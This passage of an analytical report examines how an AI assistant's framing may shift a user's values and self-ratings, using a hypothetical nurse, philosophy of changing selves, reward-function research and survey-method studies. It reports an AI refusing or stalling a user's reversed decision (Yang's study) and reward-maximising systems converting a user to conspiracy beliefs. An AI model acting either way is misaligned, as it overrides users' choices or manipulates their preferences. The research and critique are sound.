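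In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her. In middle age he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, as if he were a different person who is no longer there to release her from her promise.

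Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning undermines itself. If the older man is a different self who can't release her, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land, because one self can't make promises on behalf of another. The wife has also had twenty years to become a different self, so her own promise may no longer bind her.

The nurse has had only six months, which hardly makes her a different self, so a simpler example of Parfit's fits her better. If someone asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg, the friend can refuse them later because addiction clouds judgment. Most people think that someone who asked for a promise can always cancel it if their judgment is not clouded. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they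 should retreat. By this standard, the January page should take priority over the nurse's judgment in June only if that judgment is badly clouded. It is much less obvious that true reminders of good shifts cloud judgment than that nicotine does.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as having a child, can change what people value in ways they can't foresee. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies her argument to AI assistants and warns that an assistant that anchors users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. It also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. A system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the future selves.

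Waiting to see whether the person approves of the result doesn't always help. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people might be happy whichever way they make a life-changing decision. The nurse may be glad if she retrains or if she stays and runs a ward, and neither reaction would show that the other choice was worse. The January page can't show that either, because she wrote it before experiencing either life.

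In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that themselves transform the person making them. If the nurse has committed herself to nursing, her June statement is partly a decision about who to be, and no earlier record could prove it false.

These cases suggest asking what happened between the two statements. If the nurse ran the ward for two weeks in April and loved it, she learned something she couldn't have known in January. If nothing changed except what she and the assistant talked about, there is more reason to be suspicious of the change.

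### Drop anchor or chase the horizon

Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) describes the same conflict from the adviser's side and calls it the Anchoring Problem. An AI adviser meant to help people live by their own values must decide which values those are. It can hold to the values the user started with ("drop anchor") or follow whichever values the user now professes ("chase the horizon").

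Lang imagines an adviser that maintains a model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of their principles, and they reply that they hold no such principles. The adviser may have misdescribed them from the start, they may have changed their mind, or they may still hold the principles but deny it because living up to them is hard. An adviser that always relies on users' earlier statements will be wrong about people who have changed their minds, while one that always accepts their latest statements will help people make excuses.

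Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser talks through the conflict with the user. It asks what they used to believe, how they felt when it gave the unwelcome advice, and why the old view no longer seems right. Both must give reasons. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small and well-explained one. The adviser may decline to update its picture of the user until it gets that support, but it doesn't block the user's decisions.

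Feelings can also provide clues. A sense of having betrayed oneself suggests weakness of will, while a sense of distance from the old value suggests a real change. Lang admits that such clues can mislead. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although he is doing the right thing.

One objection is that the nurse's adviser may be the assistant whose framing is in question. Lang's tests would also work badly for her, because they are strictest about sudden, unexplained changes. Selective reminders would probably change her values gradually, and she could explain each step well because the assistant had helped her word the explanations. She would feel distant from her January page, not guilty about it. She could therefore pass every test even if the assistant's framing had produced the whole change.

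Lang calls a version of this objection the Interference Problem. An adviser that tries to describe a user's values may end up determining them, especially if the user is isolated or believes the machine knows them better than they know themselves. He replies that there is hardly any neutral way to convey information, that advertisers, friends and family already influence people's values, and that users could choose how strongly their adviser tries to influence them. By default, it could stick to factual claims worded as neutrally as possible.

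These are reasonable grounds for accepting some influence from an adviser, but they don't make the adviser a good judge of its own influence. A default of neutral, factual claims wouldn't protect the nurse, since both versions of her assistant already mention only facts.

A better reply is to keep the co-reasoning but have the nurse do it with someone who wasn't part of the six months of conversations. Similar reasoning to Lang's own supports this suggestion. He argues that an adviser can't let users personalise the rules by which it accepts changes in their values, because it might then approve a change that removed its own authority to approve anything. The nurse's sister could ask Lang's questions, and so could a different AI model with no memory of the nurse, if she gave it only the two statements and told it not to offer a verdict. That model might share some of the assistant's habits,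 but it wouldn't have spent six months choosing which shifts to mention. Either would know less about her work than the assistant does, so she would have to explain more.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The same question arises when developers decide what an AI system should maximise. They usually train it to maximise reward, using a reward function that gives each action a score representing how much people want it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when these scores can change. In simplified notation, R<sub>θ</sub>(a) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a. The cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's evaluation, so the person may score the same action differently when their cognitive state changes.

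In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates the same action +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's total approval, counted at each moment. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points and each later one gains 100. The total is 0 after two rounds, +100 after three and +800 after ten, so a system that plans more than two rounds ahead does best by converting him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is worthwhile even in a single round. In both cases his approval is sincere, but the system has changed him into someone who would give it. Training an assistant on users' June ratings would create a similar incentive.

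Using Bob's initial preferences is safer if he starts in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovers, it will draw him back in, whatever he now wants. This preference lock-in might persist even if the system asked Bob again every few months, since as a believer he would ask for more of the same. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a gentler way lock-in could happen, in which a system satisfies people's current preferences so well that it removes the friction that would have led them to reconsider.

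A system that follows people's initial preferences can even push them into a life they will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and remain one, even though he scores every step −10.

### Eight ways to choose, and none that always works

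Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It converts Bob even sooner |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks preferences in and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | It still makes Derek a poet |
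| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's right now, ignoring later steps | It serves clickbait that users come to resent |
| Privileged reward | That of one state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could be in, all of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

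The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing. The examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers picked, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often real systems would. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

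Someone might object that Bob's scores are wrong, and that if he truly hated the idea of becoming a believer, he would score it far below −100. But the believer could then raise his own score to match, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. Adding their scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

Better numbers wouldn't be enough, as another example shows. Diana is on the sofa scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge −100 while she is tired and +100 once it has energised her. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. Someone has to look at how the change came about to distinguish the two cases, because no rule based only on the scores can do so.

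### Veto, target or evidence

How much these objections matter depends on whether the nurse treats her January page as a veto, a target or a piece of evidence.

A veto blocks any decision that conflicts with the page. It gives the strongest protection against the assistant's influence, but it is justified only if the whole opening argument is right, including the claim that the earlier statement should prevail. Beck's objection and the example of the general therefore apply to it. It would also stop her from going against the page because of something she has learned since January. A veto makes most sense when a person expects their judgment to fail, as with a self-binding directive.

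Letting an assistant enforce a veto is especially risky. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six AI models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then switched to the opposite decision and asked for an email or announcement carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to deliver it in 41 of 45 runs, mostly asking the executive to explain or reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 delivered it every time. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they always complied. Some of the models apparently gave the executive's old position authority over the new one, although nobody had asked them to.

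A target is something to work toward, and the nurse can abandon it whenever she likes, so it doesn't bind her later self as a veto would. But if she tells the assistant to pursue her January goals, it may keep steering her toward them after she has stopped caring about them, which is the lock-in problem again. The assistant may also apply the goals too widely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that when an assistant had stored a preference such as "keep it brief", it could leave critical information out of answers to later questions that the user hadn't had in mind when stating it. A January goal works well as a target while she still endorses it, but she can't use it to decide whether to keep endorsing it.

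When the page serves as evidence, a conflict with her June statement prompts a review, and she then decides. The only requirement is that the assistant had no part in the page; her January self need not have been wiser, healthier or free of other influences. A disagreement between statements from different sources needs explaining, whichever is right. If she was depressed in January, the review can reveal that and she can set the page aside. Because the nurse makes the final decision in June, this use also avoids lock-in and the objection about binding a later self. A reviewer can also ask how Bob and Diana each changed, and so treat their cases differently.

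The weakness of this approach is that the person making the final decision may be the one the assistant has influenced. Bob the believer would read his old objections and laugh at them. It helps to have an outside reviewer and to postpone anything hard to undo, such as giving up a place on a training course, but neither guarantees that the user will take her January page seriously. Giving the page a veto would, but it would also bind her to the page when it was wrong.

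Reviews also have a drawback, because they can stop people from acting on a decision they have already made. Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 American adults decided to withdraw a fictional investment and asked a scripted assistant for a cancellation letter. Of those whose assistant simply wrote the letter, 88% sent it, compared with 61% of those whose assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Some of those who stopped may have been glad of the pause, because even among people whose assistant simply wrote the letter, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it.

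Pausing at least kept the decision visible. In another group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment without mentioning the change, and 75% sent it. About a quarter of those who sent it still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

Yang recommends saving such checks for decisions with high enough stakes. For the nurse, that would include whether to leave her profession, but not most of the changes in her preferences between January and June. She can also skip the check when her January and June selves would both welcome a change, as with the blackout curtains that help her sleep after night shifts.

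## Keeping the assistant out of the rating process

In June, the nurse needs a new rating to compare with the January ratings and goals she keeps in a drawer. Suppose the assistant asks for it at the end of a conversation: "You've handled some hard nights really well. How are you coping, from 0 to 10?" She thinks 5 but types 7, though she might have written 5 if she had been alone with a sheet of paper.

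The difference comes from the measurement channel, which is everything between the question and the stored answer: who asks the question, how it is worded, what device is used, and who can read the answer. In an unassisted rating, the assistant is absent from every part of this channel.

### Six steps from question to record

Without anyone having designed it to raise her score, an assistant could affect the nurse's rating at any of these steps:

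1. Choosing the question. After months of talk about difficult patients, the assistant asks how she is handling difficult patients and never asks about her sleep.
2. Wording it. "How much better are you coping?" presumes that she is coping better.
3. The moments before the answer. They have just been discussing the night she calmed a frightened patient.
4. Recording the answer. She types "6, maybe 7 in a good week", and the assistant stores a 7.
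5. Summarising it. Six monthly ratings that wander between 4 and 7 become "coping fairly well".
6. Reading it back. The assistant asks, "So you'd say you're coping well overall?" That is close enough, so she says yes.

Telling the model to be neutral may not be enough. In *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment (CLEA)*, Downes, Krys and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo interview nine people over WhatsApp twice a week during a weight-management programme in Bristol. They told the model not to lead participants. Its questions were clear and relevant, but it kept endorsing the opinions, feelings and behaviour people described, and the researchers found no case where it explored an apparent contradiction. Participants mostly spoke well of the programme and of their own habits. The model's tone may have encouraged this, but the programme may also have been good, and the study had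 no comparison group.

Recording becomes riskier when a model estimates the rating instead of asking the user for it. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) compared people's ratings of their interactions with robots to five language models' estimates of those ratings. On five-point scales, the models overestimated satisfaction, interest and especially comfort, which they rated 0.92 points too high on average. Their ratings also varied less than people's. A model that filled in the nurse's form might therefore overstate her average and miss her worst weeks.

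When an assistant reads an answer back for the user to confirm, people tend to say yes, so mistakes can get through. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, surveyed 1,800 American adults. A chatbot sorted some people's written answers into categories and asked them to confirm its choice. Asked why they thought the economy was doing well or badly, respondents accepted 96% of the chatbot's categories, while human coders agreed with only 67%. Respondents know what they meant better than a coder does, which could explain part of the gap. But they also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, although coders thought it applied to 10% to 40% of answers.

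### When a computer asks about itself

Students will probably answer more kindly when their teacher asks how the class went than when a stranger asks. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people show computers the same courtesy.

Nass and colleagues ran two studies with 30 people each. In the first, a text-based computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them, marked the test and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, answering on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. As predicted, those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than either other group did, and their answers varied less. The researchers took the smaller variation as another sign of politeness, reasoning that polite answers resemble each other more than honest ones do. The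 second study found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

The difference was large in the text-based experiment, where participants rated the computer 5.6 when it asked about itself and 4.5 when another computer asked. But each group had only ten people, so the true difference could be much smaller. The computer had also just announced that it had performed extremely well, which made the polite answer obvious. An assistant does something similar when it congratulates the nurse on her progress and then asks how she is coping.

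### Attempts to repeat the result

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA, or "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. This time the computer scored 5.7 whichever machine collected the ratings, and the answers varied about equally in the two groups. The sample was large enough that an effect of the original size would almost certainly have shown up.

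One explanation is that people have stopped treating desktop computers as social beings. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have assumed both computers shared data through the cloud, and so been polite on both. Both averages were close to the original score for the computer that asked about itself, as we would expect if participants were polite on both. But comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is risky, and nobody asked participants what they had assumed.

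A public atlas of replications lists a 2020 experiment with robots as a failed replication of Nass and colleagues' work. Age may matter too. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but a continuing one in older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51. Heyselaar's participants were about 23 on average, so they may have been the people least likely to show the effect.

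These experiments don't settle whether the effect holds for a modern assistant that says "I", remembers details about the user's children and has responded kindly for months. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but doesn't test this. A simple, direct test would have people use an assistant and then randomly assign them to be asked for a rating by either that assistant or something else. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with a current language model.

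The indirect evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed an AI in 250,000 conversations and found 81.5% blunt and only 5.6% polite. But someone who types blunt commands can still hesitate to tell the assistant that it hasn't helped. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a chatbot they had just used. Many gave it a perfect 5 when asked for an explicit rating, and the explicit ratings were significantly higher than those a model inferred from the interview answers. Politeness could explain the difference, or the inferred ratings could have been too low.

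### People also tell machines more

Survey researchers have good reasons to want a machine to ask the questions. *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, summarises field experiments in which people reported more sensitive information, such as illicit drug use, to a computer than to an interviewer or on a paper form.

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether believing that no person is listening makes people more open. Participants answered health-screening questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. The researchers told some that a program controlled it and others that a person in another room did. Those who believed it was a program reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less effort to make a good impression. Who really controlled the interviewer affected neither. The analysis covered only 154 of the 239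 people recruited, partly because it left out those who gave the wrong answer about who was in control. The effect might be weaker among people who aren't sure whether anyone is listening.

Adding a few human touches to a form doesn't seem to change its results much. Tourangeau and colleagues gave 3,047 people versions of a web survey with or without a researcher's photograph, and with personal or impersonal language. On an index of seven embarrassing admissions, such as having used cocaine, the average was 3.30 with personal language and 3.27 without. Of the effects they had predicted, they found only one, a small shift in attitudes about men's and women's roles depending on whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. They suggest that students in a laboratory may look for cues that people at home ignore, which could also help explain the strong results in the politeness experiments.

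### Why both can be true

People hold back embarrassing facts because they worry that somebody might think less of them, and answering to a machine seems to remove that worry. They also soften criticism when they are judging whoever is asking, and they can do this with a machine too. One participant in Bristol said that if the programme's leader had asked about a session they disliked, they would have said they weren't too sure, to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. They could be franker with the chatbot, but it was asking about somebody else's work, not its own.

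A more human manner may lead people to tell an assistant more, but also to care more about the impression they make on it. *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people disclosed more about themselves to a humanised survey chatbot than to a plain one, but also showed more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

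When the nurse rates her coping for the assistant, she is also partly rating the assistant. She may find it easier to tell the assistant than her ward manager that she cried in the car park. But after six months of encouragement, a low rating also implies that the encouragement hasn't worked, so she might describe her worst nights honestly and still give a generous 7. She would do better to rate her coping on a form that comes from neither the assistant nor her manager.

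### AI interviews and plain questionnaires

A form can't follow up on someone's answers, so it misses detail that a conversation could bring out. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, a chatbot asked one group to expand on their written answers, which were more specific and better explained than answers to the standard survey. The chats took about six minutes instead of three, and the extra questions raised the dropout rate at the first topic by 2 to 3 percentage points.

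More text isn't necessarily better evidence. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert person. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text in a similar amount of time. But *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites a study in which GPT-4 was worse at drawing out detailed feedback than a prepared list of follow-up questions.

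A closely controlled chatbot can collect nearly the same ratings as a form. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 132 adults in Britain and China complete the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, both on their own and with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The two scores typically differed by one point, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect) of 0.92, even though the chatbot could first chat with people for up to 20 turns to build rapport.

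The researchers left the model little room to affect the score. It went through the questionnaire's items in their usual order and matched each reply to one of the four standard answers, and ordinary code added up the points. Everyone also completed both versions, so people could have repeated answers they remembered. Of the 75 people asked to compare the two results, 53 trusted the chatbot's more, partly because of its supportive tone, but that tone is not evidence that its result was more accurate.

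In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, a GPT-led version of a short Beck depression questionnaire matched the PHQ-9 form much less closely, with a correlation of 0.45. The two questionnaires contain different questions, so the conversational format may not be the cause. The GPT-led version also agreed with participants' current diagnoses in 88.7% of cases, so a conversation can measure depression well. But the people in these depression studies were not rating the effects of a chatbot they had relied on for six months, so HopeBot's good score doesn't show that the nurse's own assistant should ask how she is coping.

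### Degrees of separation

The nurse could give her rating in five places, each further from the assistant than the one before.

| Where she answers | What it adds | Who can read or change the answer | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chat | Nothing, because the assistant handles all six steps | The assistant and its developer | Almost no effort |
| A fresh chat without memory | The model can't mention her shifts or past ratings | The developer | She has to supply any background herself |
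| A fixed form in the same app | The same words every time, and no replies | The developer | She can't ask what a question means |
| A separate provider | The developer can't choose the questions or see the answers | The other provider | Another account, and another company with her data |
| Paper | No company is involved | She can, and so can anyone who finds it | She has to remember it, store it and compare the results |

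A fresh chat probably helps least, because it has the same name and manner as the assistant the user knows, and she may not believe that it has no record of her earlier conversations. If Heyselaar's suspicion about the cloud is right, separation reduces politeness only when the user knows about it and believes it is real.

Replacing the chat with a fixed form probably brings the largest gain for the least effort, because the model no longer words the question, records the answer or reads it back. But if the form appears right after a conversation about the user's best shift, the assistant has still affected the moments before the answer. The developer also writes the form, and fixed wording can be slanted too. For example, users dismiss ChatGPT's break reminder by pressing a button labelled "This was helpful".

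A separate provider removes that conflict of interest, which matters most if the developer will use the ratings to evaluate or advertise the assistant. Paper separates the ratings from the assistant even more, but it isn't best for every question. In the field experiments that Tourangeau and colleagues summarise, people disclosed more on computers than on paper, and the nurse may write less frankly on a sheet her partner could pick up. A sheet kept in a drawer will usually do for a single rating of how she is coping. Researchers who need ratings from hundreds of nurses would find a separate online form more practical.

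### If the assistant reads the answers later

Even on a separate form, the nurse may hold back if she expects the assistant to see the result. Gratch and colleagues describe an older technique in which the interviewer reads out a question, and the person writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will eventually read their answers.

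So a delay can help, but the nurse will be talking to the assistant again the next day. If it sees that she rated herself a 4, it may offer sympathy or remind her of her good shifts, and she will know to expect that the next time she rates herself. Her ratings stay unassisted only if the assistant can't read any of them while she is still using them to check on it. The app should tell her before she answers that the assistant can't read her ratings, and this has to be true. The developer could still receive group averages through a system that the assistant can't access.

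Keeping the ratings private means the assistant can't respond to a problem it doesn't know about. HopeBot directed people who used crisis-related language to mental health helplines, but the nurse would get no such referral from writing 1 on a sheet of paper. Any form that asks about distress should therefore include a helpline number, and she should feel free to tell the assistant that she is struggling. If she writes down her rating first, the conversation can't change that month's rating, though it may affect the next one.

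### What gets past a separate form

A separate form mainly keeps users from answering to suit whoever asks, which is the last of the five ways framing can affect their reports. It also prevents last-minute reminders, so it partly limits how framing affects which facts come to mind. It doesn't help if users' standards have changed or if they now remember January differently.

Removing politeness won't always narrow the framing gap, either. If nurses with both versions of the assistant add half a point out of courtesy, both averages will fall by half a point when the nurses rate on paper instead. The ratings will be more honest, but the gap will stay the same. It narrows only if nurses add more out of courtesy for one version than for the other.

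Users might well rate an encouraging assistant more highly. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave 40 students a mock job interview with a recorded voice, which they described as either a person or a computer. Students smiled more and filled more silences for the "person", but the label didn't detectably change how they rated the interviewer. Students who got the job found the interviewer more likeable and more expert than those who didn't, whichever label it had. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest effect of the label, but it suggests that people give higher ratings to whoever brings them good news, even a machine.

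Suppose nurses who rate themselves in the chat average 6.4 with the good-shift version and 5.6 with the hard-shift version, a gap of 0.8. If courtesy accounts for 0.4 points of the first average and 0.1 of the second, the same nurses would average 6.0 and 5.5 on paper. The gap falls to 0.5, so the protection is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%. The remaining half point could include a real difference in how the two groups are coping, as well as the effects of six months of selected reminders on their standards and memories.

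The nurse still has those standards and memories when she rates herself at the kitchen table. One of the people who talked with Ernie Bot for four weeks used its "solution-focused" wording in a diary, where no chatbot was asking anything. If the nurse types 7 only to be polite, she may write 5 on paper, but if she has come to believe that 7 is right, she will write 7 there too.

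## When and how often to ask for unassisted ratings

Suppose the nurse makes her June rating on paper, without the assistant. In their last conversation, on Thursday, the assistant reminded her of the night she calmed a frightened patient. When she rates how she is coping on Sunday, she thinks first of that night. This is carry-over, the effect of earlier conversations on a rating the user makes alone. Waiting longer before rating might reduce it, if the influence fades quickly enough.

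### How long the influence lasts

The longest follow-up concerns political opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI that argued one side, and rate it again. Right after the conversation, the AI had moved them by 12.9 points compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of a similar effect remained after one month.

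Changes in how people see themselves may last longer. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised people's ratings of their own intellectual humility, and the estimated effect was the same size 14 days later. The estimate is imprecise, so up to half of the effect could have faded. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found no fading after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants.

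Carry-over isn't automatic, though. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural research company BIT, tested it directly. People who had to consult an AI were less inclined to stick with a worse meeting room just because they had already paid for it. But when they faced a similar choice about a cinema ticket minutes later without the AI, they did no better than people who had never had its help.

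Most of these people had a single conversation. The nurse has one after most shifts, so each conversation can renew any effect that has faded since the last. There seems to be little evidence on what happens to self-ratings when such conversations stop after months.

### What a break can and can't remove

None of these studies measured people after two days, so the effect of a two-day break is a guess. If 39% of an effect is left after a month and it fades at a constant rate, two days would remove about 6% of it, shrinking a framing gap of 0.8 points to about 0.75. Two days may remove more than that, because influence probably fades fast at first and then more slowly. A constant rate would leave almost nothing after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 14%.

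A short break is better at removing the most recent effects of a conversation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking avatars that promote greener shopping, notes that many experiments measure attitudes while the conversation is still fresh in people's minds. Mood also matters. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than cold ones did, though this difference shrank over the sessions. If the nurse rates herself before she opens the app that day, she avoids most of these effects with no extra effort.

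A break of several weeks should remove more carry-over, but it also changes the life she is rating. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person, partly because some asked friends and colleagues for help instead. Their general emotional state did not detectably change. Two weeks after the break, they also felt more competent than the one-day group, although the difference was not significant when the break ended.

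If the nurse took two weeks off from the assistant and then rated her coping at 6 instead of 7, she couldn't tell whether the assistant's framing had worn off or her life had changed. A two-day break would probably disturb her life less, since the difference in social contact between the two groups grew over the two weeks.

Even a short break from the assistant can affect a user's self-rating, which then partly measures how it feels to be without the assistant. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The participants were frustrated and put tasks off, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some also took more pride in work they had done alone.

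### Three schedules for the nurse

| Schedule | What it captures | What it misses | Ratings in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five brief prompts a day | How she feels during and after particular shifts | Her overall judgment, and any hour when she can't look at her phone | About 900 |
| One rating a week | Gradual change over months | Bad days between ratings | 26 |
| One rating a month, after two days without the assistant | Her view when no conversation is fresh | Most of the month, and how she copes with the assistant's help | 6 |

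The daily prompts are a form of experience sampling, in which people repeatedly answer short questionnaires during daily life. Asking "How are you coping right now?" leaves less room for selective memory than asking "How have you coped this month?" But a cheering chat ten minutes before a prompt may affect the rating, and the prompts miss moments when people can't answer, such as while resuscitating a patient.

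If she always gives her weekly rating on Sunday and seldom works Sundays, she will mostly record how she feels when rested. Rating every eighth day would change the weekday each time, which helps unless her rota also repeats every eight days. The problem is worse with the monthly schedule, because she can most easily do without the assistant when she is off work.

The weekly rating looks like the best default. She could add a week of daily prompts in January and another in June, which would show whether her overall judgment has drifted from how her days feel.

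### How many prompts people answer

People in experience sampling studies answer most of their prompts. Wrzus and Neubauer (2022), in *Ecological momentary assessment*, found an average of 79% across 477 articles. For adults, *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* gives 82%, and *Understanding health behaviours in context* gives 81%. But half of the 633 studies in that last review lasted 14 days or less, and the nurse would have to keep answering prompts for six months.

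Heavier schedules can get lower response rates. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) sent 626 Europeans about 11.5 prompts a day for a week. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* reports that they answered 63%, with lower rates in the evenings and at weekends. The study excluded shift workers, so a nurse who works shifts might well answer fewer.

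Asking once a day seems easier to sustain than asking several times a day. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* found that, in studies of adolescents and young adults, participants completed 91% of daily diaries, compared with 77% of prompts sent several times a day. Adolescents in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* completed 83% of their diaries over 100 days, though they earned a euro for each one and could win bonuses. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2022) found, across 488 studies, that compliance was lower with more prompts or more days. Other reviews have found no such pattern, and none of these figures apply directly to weekly or monthly ratings.

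All these percentages leave out people who refuse to take part. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) found that 67% of the young people approached agreed to join, and that those who joined answered 72% of prompts. Researchers therefore got less than half of the answers they would have had if everyone approached had joined and answered every prompt. Only about 3% of those who joined dropped out, but drop-out rose with the length of the study. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites earlier reviews of mostly or partly adult samples, with drop-out between 7% and 19%. Payment also raises these percentages. In *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm*, 83.5% of the studies offered money, but the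 nurse will not be paid.

### When rating changes the answer

Measurement can itself cause changes, including in what people do, and researchers call this reactivity. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites a ten-day study in which women at risk of heart disease took about 800 more steps on the first day than on later ones. If the nurse has to rate her coping every evening, she might start going to bed earlier. That would be good for her, but it would be harder to tell whether the assistant had caused any improvement.

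Reactivity can also change how people report the same behaviour. Toledo and colleagues had 315 American adults wear a motion sensor for a week and report their sitting and activity five times a day. Over the week, reports from participants asked about the previous two hours drifted modestly away from the sensor readings, while reports from those asked about the previous five minutes showed no detectable drift. Sensors can't record coping, but the result favours asking the nurse about today instead of the past month.

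Practice may also make people careless. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long study in which the share of answers given suspiciously fast rose from 3% to 8%. It also describes initial elevation, in which people report stronger feelings, especially negative ones, in their first few ratings than in later ones, for no apparent reason. This could make the nurse's first January ratings look too bleak and her later ones look like progress. She could treat the first two or three as practice.

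The evidence is mixed on whether repeated prompts change people's answers. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of people with suicidal thoughts, found that neither positive nor negative mood drifted up or down over repeated prompts. Where prompts do change answers, asking less often may not prevent it. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people's sense of knowing what they felt increased over time regardless of how many prompts they received each day.

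### The ratings nobody makes

A missing rating does little harm if the app crashed at random, but more if the nurse skipped it because of how she felt. Suppose she would rate half her weeks 7 and the other half 3, for an average of 5. If she answers in every good week but only every second bad one, her recorded ratings will average about 5.7.

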